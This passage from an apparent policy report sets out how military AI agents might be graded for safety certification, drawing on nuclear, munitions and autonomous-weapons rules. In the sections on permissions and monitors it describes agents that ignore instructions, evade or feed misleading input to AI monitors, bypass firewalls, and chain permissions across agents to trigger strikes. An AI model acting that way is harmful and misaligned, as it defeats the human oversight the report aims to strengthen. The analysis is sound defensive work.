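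CYBERSAFE's boundary is much less clear than SUBSAFE's. The Department of the Navy (2016) applied CYBERSAFE to "mission critical" information technology and told the heads of the Navy and Marine Corps to identify it, but set no measurable threshold. CYBERSAFE also reverses a basic choice made in SUBSAFE, which Sullivan told Congress is not concerned with whether a submarine can complete its mission. CYBERSAFE exists to protect missions, and almost any networked system matters to some mission.

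Several authors want AI developers to learn from established safety engineering, though their proposals are broader than an AI version of SUBSAFE. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply lessons from critical systems such as aircraft flight control to AI safety frameworks, and they first ask what the system is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) addresses military AI more pointedly, accusing AI companies and safety organizations of replacing traditional methods with ill-defined alternatives that lower safety thresholds and speed up military adoption. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* adds that there is no evidence that military AI systems meet even rudimentary safety engineering principles.

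The main objection is that the traditional methods depend on evidence that is not available for AI models. A weld record is useful because engineers understand how steel fails under pressure, but even a complete record of a model's training does not let anyone predict its behavior in the same way. This is a strong objection to certifying a model by its construction history. It is a weaker objection to certifying the barriers around the model, because inspectors can check a one-way data link or a list of permissions much as they check a valve. SUBSAFE's rule about signing for later work would also suit an agent whose permissions change often.

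### Looking for an equivalent of milligrams

The regimes use quite different boundaries, and only chemical surety has a simple number.

| Regime | What is inside | Measurable limit | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical surety | Listed chemicals | Milligrams | Accidents in 1968 and 1969, though the link is uncertain |
| Biological surety | Listed pathogens and toxins | None for live pathogens | Anthrax letters in 2001, the year the program began |
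| Tier 1 | The most dangerous select agents | None; experts weigh four criteria | Presidential order in 2010 |
| SUBSAFE | Parts that keep water out or allow recovery | A physical boundary on diagrams | Loss of Thresher in 1963 |
| CYBERSAFE | Mission-critical computer systems | None | Concern about cyberattacks |

A disaster often comes first, but Tier 1 shows that officials can also create a stricter class by working through an existing list.

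Milligrams are a suitable unit for sarin because a milligram is about as toxic in one laboratory as in another, and the amount in a vial cannot increase unless someone adds more. A similar unit for AI agents is hard to find. Some regulators, including the European Union, measure the computation used to train a model, but every deployment of that model would then get the same score, whatever its permissions. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so scores from different years would not be comparable.

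The number of machines or accounts that an agent can alter is a better candidate, because it describes the deployment and an administrator can work it out in advance. But ten thousand office laptops may matter less than one controller at a dam. The number can also rise without anyone's approval if the agent finds a password. In this respect the agent is more like a bacterium, which can multiply, than like sarin.

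A quantity limit works best when an agent can cause harm only through a fixed physical stock. If an agent's only permission is to fire four missiles from one launcher, the number and type of missiles limit the direct damage it can do.

The test behind the chemical limits may be more useful than the limits themselves. An official could exempt a deployment if an ordinary user with the same access could readily cause any serious harm that the deployment could cause. The comparison would have to allow for speed, because an agent may do in minutes what would take a person weeks. It would also need a limit on the total, just as 800 exempt vials are more dangerous than one, because hundreds of copies of a model, each with modest permissions, could all make the same mistake at once.

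This test could rule out many harmless deployments, but it would not show which of the rest belong in the top tier. To identify those, officials would probably need an approach closer to Tier 1's, with a short list of severe consequences and experts to judge which deployments could cause them.

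## How conventional munitions and autonomous weapons are graded

The Department of Defense already grades how bad an accident could be under *MIL-STD-882E*, its 2012 standard for system safety, which applies to everything from forklifts to fighter aircraft. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, programs must also use it to assess hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. If its grades separated the most dangerous agents from the rest, officials would not need a new test to decide which agents need the strictest certification.

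### The risk matrix

Engineers start with a hazard, a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. They first rate how severe the resulting accident could be, using four categories. An accident falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
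| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no days of work | Under $100,000 |

The standard also has a scale for environmental damage. Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of the item and look up the risk level in a matrix. The numerical ranges below are an example from the standard's appendix.

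| Probability | Range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

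A sixth probability level, "eliminated," is for hazards that designers have removed altogether.

Suppose a robotic loader has a 1 in 500 chance of crushing someone during its service life. That is a catastrophic hazard with an "occasional" probability, so the risk is "high." If engineers add a sensor that stops the arm when a person comes near, and the chance falls to 1 in 50,000, the probability becomes "remote" and the risk drops to "serious."

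The level of risk determines who may accept it. A program manager can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the military department or agency. For serious and high risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also agree.

Before anyone accepts a risk, the program has to try to reduce it. The standard ranks the ways to do this, from most to least preferred: removing the hazard from the design, changing the design to lower the risk, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. A rule that an officer must approve an agent's proposals is only a procedure if the agent could fire without the approval, but a key that the officer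 must turn before the launcher will fire is a safety device.

### Grading software by what it controls

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of similar valves. Software has no comparable record, because the same code may work perfectly until it meets an unusual input and then fail every time. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with a "software control category." Whitford, in a tutorial on the standard, gives its definition, which combines autonomy, command authority and redundant fault tolerance. The five categories are:

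1. **Autonomous:** The software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably detect a problem and intervene in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** The software controls the equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** The software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
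4. **Influential:** The software supplies safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** The software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information.

Combining the category with the severity of the possible accident gives a criticality index, where 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
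|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor," which is how thoroughly the program must examine the software. Software at index 5 needs no safety work once engineers have confirmed that it belongs there. Index 4 requires only safety testing. Index 3 requires more thorough testing and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

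A program that leaves some of this work undone must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

### One agent, graded twice

Suppose an Army brigade uses an AI agent to pair sensors with weapons. The agent watches drone video, identifies enemy vehicles and picks a rocket launcher within range of each. The main hazard is that it mistakes a friendly unit for an enemy one. Rockets could then kill American soldiers, so the severity is catastrophic.

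In the first deployment, the agent sends each pairing to an officer, and the launcher accepts commands only from that officer. The officer checks the target against a separate map of friendly positions, and the launcher rejects any coordinates inside a no-fire zone. Because a person must complete the command and independent safeguards cover the hazard, the agent is redundant fault tolerant and its index is 2.

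In the second deployment, the agent fires by itself within seconds of a detection, and nothing else can stop a mistaken launch. It is now classed as autonomous, and its index is 1. The program must analyze the code as well as the design. If it doesn't finish the work, the risk is rated high instead of serious, so a more senior official must accept it.

The change may seem small, given that the second agent decides alone whom to attack. Adding an effective abort mechanism would make that agent semi-autonomous, but its index would still be 1.

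The first deployment's grade also depends on how good the officer's check is. If the officer sees only the agent's own picture of the battlefield and the launcher has no no-fire zones, the safeguards are not independent, so the agent no longer qualifies as redundant fault tolerant. The cautious choice is then to treat it as semi-autonomous, with an index of 1, the same as it would get without human approval. A program manager who wanted less work could argue instead that the agent only gives advice and is therefore "influential," which would bring the index to 3. That argument would be weak if the officer had to catch the agent's errors to prevent deaths, but it shows how much the grade can depend on who assigns the category.

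Code analysis also suits large AI models poorly, because nobody can audit their weights line by line. A program with an index of 1, the highest, would probably have to leave part of the analysis incomplete, record a high risk and ask a senior official to accept it. The index therefore does not keep such an agent out of service, because an official under pressure to field it could accept the risk.

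### The top of the matrix

An accident counts as catastrophic if it causes at least one death or $10 million in losses. The category has no upper limit, so it includes the death of one mechanic, the loss of a single modern fighter jet, and the destruction of a city.

The bottom of the probability scale has a similar problem, because "improbable" covers everything below 1 in 1 million. An agent with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a single soldier during its service life would cause 0.0000005 expected deaths, while an agent with the same chance of killing 100,000 people would cause 0.05. Both risks are rated medium, and a program manager may accept either. The nuclear regime sets some of its limits far below 1 in 1 million.

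If every agent that could cause a catastrophic accident needed surety-grade certification, the top tier would include nearly every armed agent and many unarmed ones. Officials could narrow it by also requiring an index of 1. The tier would still include a driverless truck that could run someone over, but it might exclude a targeting agent that could do far more damage, because an officer's approval of its proposals might keep it at index 2.

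The matrix is reasonable for most military equipment, which cannot kill thousands of people, and a program office should take one possible death seriously. The standard lets the military departments approve their own definitions and matrix. The Air Force has already added higher categories for nuclear consequences, and the Department of Defense could do the same for AI agents, perhaps starting at 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Officials would have to choose those thresholds themselves, since the existing standard gives no basis for picking one figure over another.

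Even a severity scale with more levels would miss some serious consequences. An agent that mistakenly fires across a border may kill nobody and destroy only a cheap radar. The accident would be graded marginal or negligible based on its direct damage, even though the other government might respond with a much larger attack.

### Fuzes and the munitions board

Conventional weapons also have regimes stricter than a general risk matrix but lighter than nuclear surety. One is MIL-STD-1316, the Department of Defense's design standard for fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. Under this standard, the calculated chance that a fuze arms or fires before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence may not exceed 1 in 1 million. A fuze normally needs at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming. At least one must respond to something that happens during or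 after launch, such as the shell's acceleration or spin.

The fuze limit has the same exponent as the limit on an inadvertent prearm signal in a nuclear delivery vehicle, though the units differ. A strict numerical limit is not enough to make a regime surety-grade. Nuclear weapons are also subject to personnel screening, a two-person rule and regular inspections, and artillery shells have no comparable controls.

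A similar design could help contain an AI agent. A false message alone cannot arm a fuze that requires the force of a launch. An agent's command to fire could likewise take effect only under a physical condition that the agent cannot create or imitate. This would protect against firing at the wrong time, but not against firing at the wrong target.

The Air Force also requires safety certification for whole munitions. The Department of the Air Force (2025) traces its Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board to 1965, when a disaster at Bien Hoa Air Base in South Vietnam made munitions safety urgent. The board now has 14 voting members, each from a different command or agency. The Air Force's chief of safety must certify every new munition before it enters the inventory, even if another service has already certified it.

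The board covers bombs, missiles, fuzes, guns, guidance units, bomb racks and the equipment that tests them. It excludes nuclear systems, lasers and other directed-energy weapons, and general-purpose equipment such as commercial forklifts. It also excludes drones launched from the ground, unless they are designed to deliver munitions or use rockets to take off.

The board in effect sorts items into tiers by complexity. A complex munition needs a detailed safety study, which the board reviews and the chief of safety must approve. Simpler items, such as decoy flares, usually need a shorter study that does not go to the chief of safety. For small-arms ammunition or a modified bomb sling, the board's executive secretary can issue a letter.

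In November 2025 the Air Force made two changes relevant to AI agents. The first gave the board sole authority to set the probability of a hazard in the munition itself, regardless of higher-level safeguards. An aircraft program can still count its own procedures when calculating overall risk, but it cannot use them to lower the board's figure for the munition. The same separation would be useful for an AI agent. Evaluators could first record how often the agent makes dangerous proposals, and others could then estimate how many of those a human supervisor would catch. Otherwise, a program might describe an unreliable agent as safe because it assumed the supervisor was alert.

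The second change created a faster route for urgent needs. The board's chair can sign a memorandum listing the hazards, including any that the design does not adequately control, and other officials decide whether to accept the resulting risk. The program manager must begin to pursue full certification within 180 days or agree on an alternative with the chair. The Air Force set the change to expire after one year, in November 2026, unless it revised the underlying instruction first. Urgent AI projects would need a comparable exception, because without one, commanders would be tempted to work around the certification rules.

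The board certifies that a munition is safe by design, and it mainly looks for ways the munition could explode at the wrong moment. It would not catch an agent's most important mistakes, such as giving a safe missile the coordinates of a hospital.

### Which autonomous weapons need senior review

A different policy, Directive 3000.09, covers target selection. Its first version dates from November 2012 and its most recent known update from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous.

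The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack, though officials often cite such a "human in the loop" requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon:

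- keeps its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator;
- takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- has gone through realistic tests, including tests against an adversary's countermeasures;
- has passed a legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

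1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel, such as incoming missiles.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
4. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

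These exemptions depend on who selects the target, what the target is and why the weapon is there, not on how much damage a failure could do. An armed robot that selects individual enemy soldiers needs approval from the three officials, even though its worst failure might kill only a handful of people. An air defense system can be exempt even if it might mistake an airliner for an attacking aircraft and kill hundreds. This is consistent with the directive's purpose, which is to control the delegation of decisions about force, but it means that the weapons that need senior review are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

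The review also falls short of surety-grade certification. The directive requires thorough testing, trained operators and monitoring after the weapon enters service, but it does not require a verifier from outside the developer's company or inspections of each unit every two years. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting military objectives, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk."

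Nuclear rules make frequent software updates difficult, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. Quick reprogramming suits AI, whose faults often appear only in use, but each correction can introduce a new fault. Later changes therefore need further testing, and a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Replacing an agent's underlying model could require a new review, but the directive does not specify how different the new model must be.

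It also leaves the first decision about whether a weapon needs review to the military departments and other defense organizations, which must submit any weapon that does. A working group can advise them, but only when they ask. For exempt weapons, the department's acquisition guidance must require a written record of the decision. The Air Force's nuclear regime is stricter here, because its safety center decides unclear cases.

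### The update and the Senate bill

The 2023 text may no longer be current. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. Public reporting does not make clear whether the department has since issued the update or, if it has, what changed. Just Security argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" with the newer idea of "agentic warfare."

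Congress may also turn parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the existing review process in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished marking up on June 10. The draft would require ways to intervene in or stop a system's operation, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

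The repository could be especially useful for grading agents, since officials now have little evidence about how often agents fail in military use. Testing might be harder to improve, because the draft gives an important role to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill was still undecided on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI.

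### Agents that only recommend targets

Many military agents will propose targets without controlling a weapon. If such an agent is part of a weapon system, the 2023 directive treats the system as semi-autonomous. The directive expressly allows software to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank targets already selected, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select individual targets or "specific target groups." A semi-autonomous system that meets this condition needs testing under the directive but no senior review.

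The term "specific target group" is fairly narrow. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An officer who approves six launchers that the agent has found has selected the targets. If the officer instead tells the agent to attack any launcher of that type, the agent selects the targets, and a weapon designed to work that way is autonomous.

A separate planning agent that sends recommendations to many units is harder to classify. The directive covers only weapon systems, and it uses the department's dictionary definition, which includes the equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of that equipment, or that it isn't, because a launcher works without it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike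 should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

This proposal would close a gap, because one targeting agent may influence more strikes than a single launcher could carry out. But its scope would be as hard to limit as that of certification for nuclear planning software. It would also achieve less than it seems to for agents that only recommend targets, because if an operator still selected the targets, the software would count as semi-autonomous and remain exempt from senior review. To bring these agents under that review, the department would have to change the exemption as well as the definition.

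The exemption would also apply if the operator's decision were hasty. Suppose an agent lists 300 individual targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, an average of two seconds each. The directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgment may rule this out, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time and does not require a separate source of information. The software method in MIL-STD-882E handles this better because a human check lowers an agent's grade only if the safeguards are independent.

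The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so an agent that could shut down a foreign power grid would need no senior review under it, whether or not a person approved the attack. It excludes unarmed platforms too, even if the information they report leads directly to a strike.

Even for armed systems, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. Suppose an agent has working credentials for a launcher and written instructions to wait for an officer's approval. The weapon can count as semi-autonomous because the agent's designers intend it to attack only targets that the officer selects. But if the launcher would accept the agent's command without that approval, only the agent's compliance with its instructions prevents an unapproved launch.

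## Judging an agent by what its permissions allow

The intentions of an agent's designers may make an unapproved launch less likely, but they don't limit the damage it would cause. An official who sorts agents by possible harm therefore has to look at which commands the launcher will accept from the agent. A deployment's worst credible consequence is the greatest harm it could plausibly cause if the agent misbehaved, counting only safeguards the agent cannot alter.

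Other measures would sort some deployments differently. Intended use is the easiest to look up, but it leaves out other actions that an agent's permissions allow. The assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list was intended only to book classes. Expected harm depends on the probability of each outcome, which officials do not yet know when they sort the agents. A model's capability is the same wherever the model runs, so it does not show that a mediocre model with a launcher's credentials could do more harm than a brilliant one that reads weather archives.

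An agent's capability affects which consequences are credible. A weak model connected to a badly secured server may be unable to exploit it, while a more capable replacement might break in within minutes. A deployment can therefore need a higher tier after a model upgrade, even if its permissions haven't changed.

"Credible" also has to rule out some scenarios. Otherwise, even an agent that orders spare parts would count as able to start a world war, through a long enough chain of accidents. One workable rule requires an analyst to write out every step from the agent's first action to the harm, and to name the permission or plausible human mistake that makes each step possible. Reviewers can then dispute particular steps.

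### Sorting before counting the controls

The US government already sorts nuclear facilities in roughly this way. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization and Accident Analysis Techniques for Compliance with DOE Order 5480.23* (1992) has three hazard categories. An accident could do significant harm beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, elsewhere on the site at a Category 2 facility, and only close to the accident at a Category 3 facility. Facilities below Category 3 are exempt from the strict safety analysis, though not from ordinary radiation protection.

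A manager first compares the amount of each radioactive substance with a threshold in a table. If the building holds several substances, the manager divides each amount by its threshold and adds the results. A building with 50% of the threshold for one substance, 40% for another and 20% for a third has a total of 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1 and puts the building in the higher category. This screening needs no detailed calculation, and when the answer is unclear, the manager should choose the higher category.

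After a hazard analysis, the manager sets the category by assuming an "unmitigated release." The analysis accounts for the material's quantity, form and location, how easily it would disperse, and any energy source that could spread it. It excludes safety features such as ventilation and fire suppression.

It makes sense to ignore safety features when assigning a category, because the category determines how closely anyone examines them. If a laboratory could claim a low category because it had sprinklers, it might skip the analysis that would have found them broken. Any scheme for AI agents risks the same problem. A program office could describe its agent as low-risk because a monitor watches it, and the low tier would excuse the office from showing that the monitor works.

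The nuclear factors have fairly close equivalents for agents:

| Nuclear facility | AI agent | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of material | Number of systems the agent can change | Yes |
| Form, such as powder or solid metal | Whether the agent can only read or can also write | Yes |
| Location | Which networks the agent can reach | Yes |
| Energy sources that could spread the material | Weapons, valves or other agents that act on its commands | Yes |
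| Fire suppression and ventilation | Instructions, trained refusals and monitoring | No |

The thresholds depend on the assumptions used to calculate them. The department accepts three versions of its method, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) criticized one of them for making less cautious assumptions about how the lungs absorb radioactive particles. Under that version, a Category 3 building could hold up to 162 curies of plutonium-239, compared with 67.6 under the department's 2018 standard. The Department of Energy (2023) replied that its existing methods gave adequate protection, but it planned to replace them with a single standard.

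The board also found that a facility whose screening puts it below Category 3 never gets the more careful final categorization, so nobody may notice if the screening was wrong. A scheme for agents would have the same weakness if it required no second review of agents placed in the lowest tier.

### Would every agent reach the top tier?

One objection is that almost any agent on a network would end up in the top tier. Suppose an agent sorts email for a supply office and can send messages in an officer's name. One of those messages could persuade an administrator to reset a password, and the new password could give the agent access to a server that controls the base's fuel pumps. Human intruders have done similar things using only email. If the assessment ignores all controls on the agent, the worst the email agent can do is close to the worst anyone could do on that network. Hundreds of agents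 would then be in the top tier, and there would be too few qualified people to examine them.

This objection succeeds against a rule that ignores every safeguard, but the Department of Energy's rule takes some into account. Its supplementary guidance (Department of Energy, 2007) lets a facility leave some material out of its total. Sealed sources qualify if their design has passed tests for heat, impact and puncture. Material in "Type B" shipping containers, which must be able to survive severe accidents, also qualifies if the analyst shows that no accident in the building could break the containers. A facility can also count two parts of a building separately if the analyst shows that the material in one cannot interact with the material in the other.

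These safeguards all keep working without anyone's cooperation. By contrast, a facility may not cite its staff's compliance with preventive procedures as grounds for claiming that an accidental chain reaction is impossible.

The corresponding test for an AI agent is whether it could alter the safeguard, much as the Air Force tests whether a component could alter a critical signal. "Alter" has to include bypassing the safeguard as well as switching it off, because an agent that cannot edit a filter may still find a command that the filter does not recognize.

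Suppose an agent at an air base reads aircraft sensor records and drafts repair orders. Its server shares a network with the controllers for the base's fuel tanks, and the program office lists four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Could the agent defeat it? | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to touch nothing except repair orders | Yes, by not complying | None |
| A second AI model that reads the agent's actions and can suspend it | Possibly, because the agent writes much of what the monitor reads | None without strong evidence |
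| A firewall in front of the fuel controllers | Yes, because the agent has an administrator account that also manages the firewall | None |
| Mechanical relief valves on the tanks | No | Full, but only against excess pressure |

The relief valves would stop a tank from bursting but not from emptying onto the ground. For an agent that writes repair orders, the worst credible consequence is therefore a large fuel spill, perhaps a fire, and a base that cannot launch aircraft for days.

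Now suppose the office moves the agent to a separate server. Sensor records arrive over a one-way link, and repair orders leave only on paper, which a mechanic reads. The agent can no longer send anything to the fuel controllers. It could still cause a crash by omitting an inspection, so it needs proper testing, but the worst credible consequence is now the loss of an aircraft and its crew. The reply to the objection works in this case. The change would probably cost much less than surety-grade certification, so a rule based on permissions gives program offices a reason to remove access that their agents do not need.

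An agent stays in the lower tier only while the barrier is in place. The department's 2007 guidance requires facilities to protect the conditions that justify a category and to reassess the category when those conditions change. It also counts the largest amount of material that may be in open containers at any one time. By the same reasoning, if technicians connect the repair agent's server to the base network for two hours a month to install updates, officials would have to classify the agent by what it could do in those two hours.

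Some agents would still lack an adequate barrier and would stay in a high tier. A list of an agent's permissions is also a less reliable guide for cyber tools, because their effects can spread well beyond the systems the agent touches.

### Working back from wrong answers

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest that a program office decide which permissions to cut by starting from the agent's mistakes. The office tests the agent on questions modeled on its future work and, for each significant wrong answer, lists the permissions the agent would need to carry it out. It then removes those needed for the wrong answer but not for the right one.

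Their example is an agent that helps an intelligence agency classify documents. Someone has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing. Some lines have a classification marking and others have none. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary, and the agent has four options:

- **A:** Mark every unmarked line top secret, and summarize the rest without mentioning the change.
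- **B:** Mark every unmarked line unclassified, and include those lines in the summary.
- **C:** Leave the lines unmarked, and include them anyway.
- **D:** Propose a marking for each line, ask a human classifier to review the proposals, leave those lines out of the summary and tell the analyst.

Option D is correct. Option A would classify too much, and B and C could show top secret material to someone not cleared to see it. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the agent would plausibly need for the three wrong options, and they remove the permissions to write markings into the notes and to use unmarked lines in a summary. The agent can still do what D requires, because it can read the notes, propose markings with a confidence level and send the analyst a summary.

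The example illustrates the method without testing a real model, and it shows a limitation. None of the wrong options has the agent copying a line clearly marked top secret into the summary, so the method leaves the agent able to read top secret notes and send text to an analyst with a secret clearance. Together, those abilities are enough for a serious leak. One of the remaining permissions limits summaries to lines the analyst may see, but something outside the model has to enforce that limit, and Pistillo and colleagues assume the enforcement is effective. A separate program could enforce the limit by removing the other lines before a second copy of the model wrote the summary.

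The method is useful for removing permissions that no task requires, and an office can generate the evidence itself. It is less useful for finding the worst credible consequence, because someone must first think of the mistake and write it into a question.

### When harmless permissions combine

Permissions can also combine across agents. A headquarters might have three agents. A reading agent can open every intelligence report and write summaries to a shared folder, but cannot contact anyone. A messaging agent can read the folder and send messages to units, but cannot give orders. A tasking agent can assign armed drones to targets, but only when it receives a request in the proper format. An official who examined each agent separately would probably worry only about the tasking agent, and might find the rule about requests reassuring.

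Then the reading agent summarizes an old report that describes a truck park as an enemy depot. The messaging agent formats the summary as a request and sends it on, and the tasking agent assigns a drone. None of the agents has exceeded its permissions, but together they could turn one sentence in a report into an airstrike. An enemy could get the same result deliberately by planting a false report.

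Officials should therefore count whatever other agents would do in response to a deployment's output as part of that deployment's worst credible consequence. A sensible default, taken from the nuclear rule on separate parts of a building, is to assume that agents interact unless an analyst shows that they cannot. Adding up fractions of a threshold, as managers do for radioactive substances, would not work here, because two batches of plutonium are each dangerous alone, whereas the reading agent and the tasking agent are dangerous mainly in combination.

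A single agent can also accumulate harm through a series of small steps. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes military agents whose tool calls (single uses of an outside program) are each minor and authorized but together become irreversible. As a remedy, Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget." Every tool call gets a score from 0, for something like reading a database, to 1, for something like transmitting a weapon-release authorization. The agent's running total is

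*I*(*t*) = *ι*(*a*₁) + *ι*(*a*₂) + … + *ι*(*a*ₜ),

where *ι*(*a*ⱼ) is the score of its *j*th tool call. When the total reaches a budget that the commander has set, the agent must stop and ask for permission to continue. A group of agents also has a collective budget. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but only 25 between them, so they cannot all spend their full allowance, which would come to 40.

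The budget would catch an agent that drifts slowly toward something serious, but simply adding scores would still let an armed agent with a budget of 5 transmit five weapon-release authorizations before it had to stop. Addition also misses steps that are harmful only in combination. An agent can restore a deleted file if a backup exists, and it can replace a deleted backup if the file exists. If each deletion scores 0.1, the agent can destroy the data by deleting both, with a total score of only 0.2. The scores would have to change with the situation, which makes them much harder to assign in advance.

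An irreversibility budget should lower an agent's tier only if the agent cannot change the running total. In Sahoo's design, the agent keeps that total itself, although procurement officials must verify that the agent cannot bypass the limit. The total would be easier to trust if the software that relays the agent's commands kept it instead.

### When human approval should count

Most military plans for AI agents rely on a person to approve important actions. Officials should hold this approval to the same standard as any other safeguard. If the weapon really cannot fire without it, the approval's value as a safeguard depends on whether the approver has enough time and independent information to catch a mistake.

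The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 shows how little time there may be. US Central Command used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested munitions. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It also reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days and cites a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day.

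| Tempo | Approvals per hour | Time per approval, one at a time | Reviewers on duty if each approval takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 42 | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 14 | 4 minutes | 7 |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 208 | 17 seconds | 104 |

The calculation assumes one approval for each target or strike, spread evenly over the day. The number of people who reviewed targets is not public, and they may have vetted many of them before the war, so the calculation does not prove that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. If a careful check took half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require 21 people on duty at all times, or about 63 people in eight-hour shifts. A large command could manage that, but 5,000 targets a day would require more than 300 people.

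### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March, while a later United Nations count was 157. The Decoder estimates that 120 of the dead were children.

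According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were likely responsible for the attack on the Iranian primary school and that the cause was outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target because it had once been part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had bright walls and playgrounds. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

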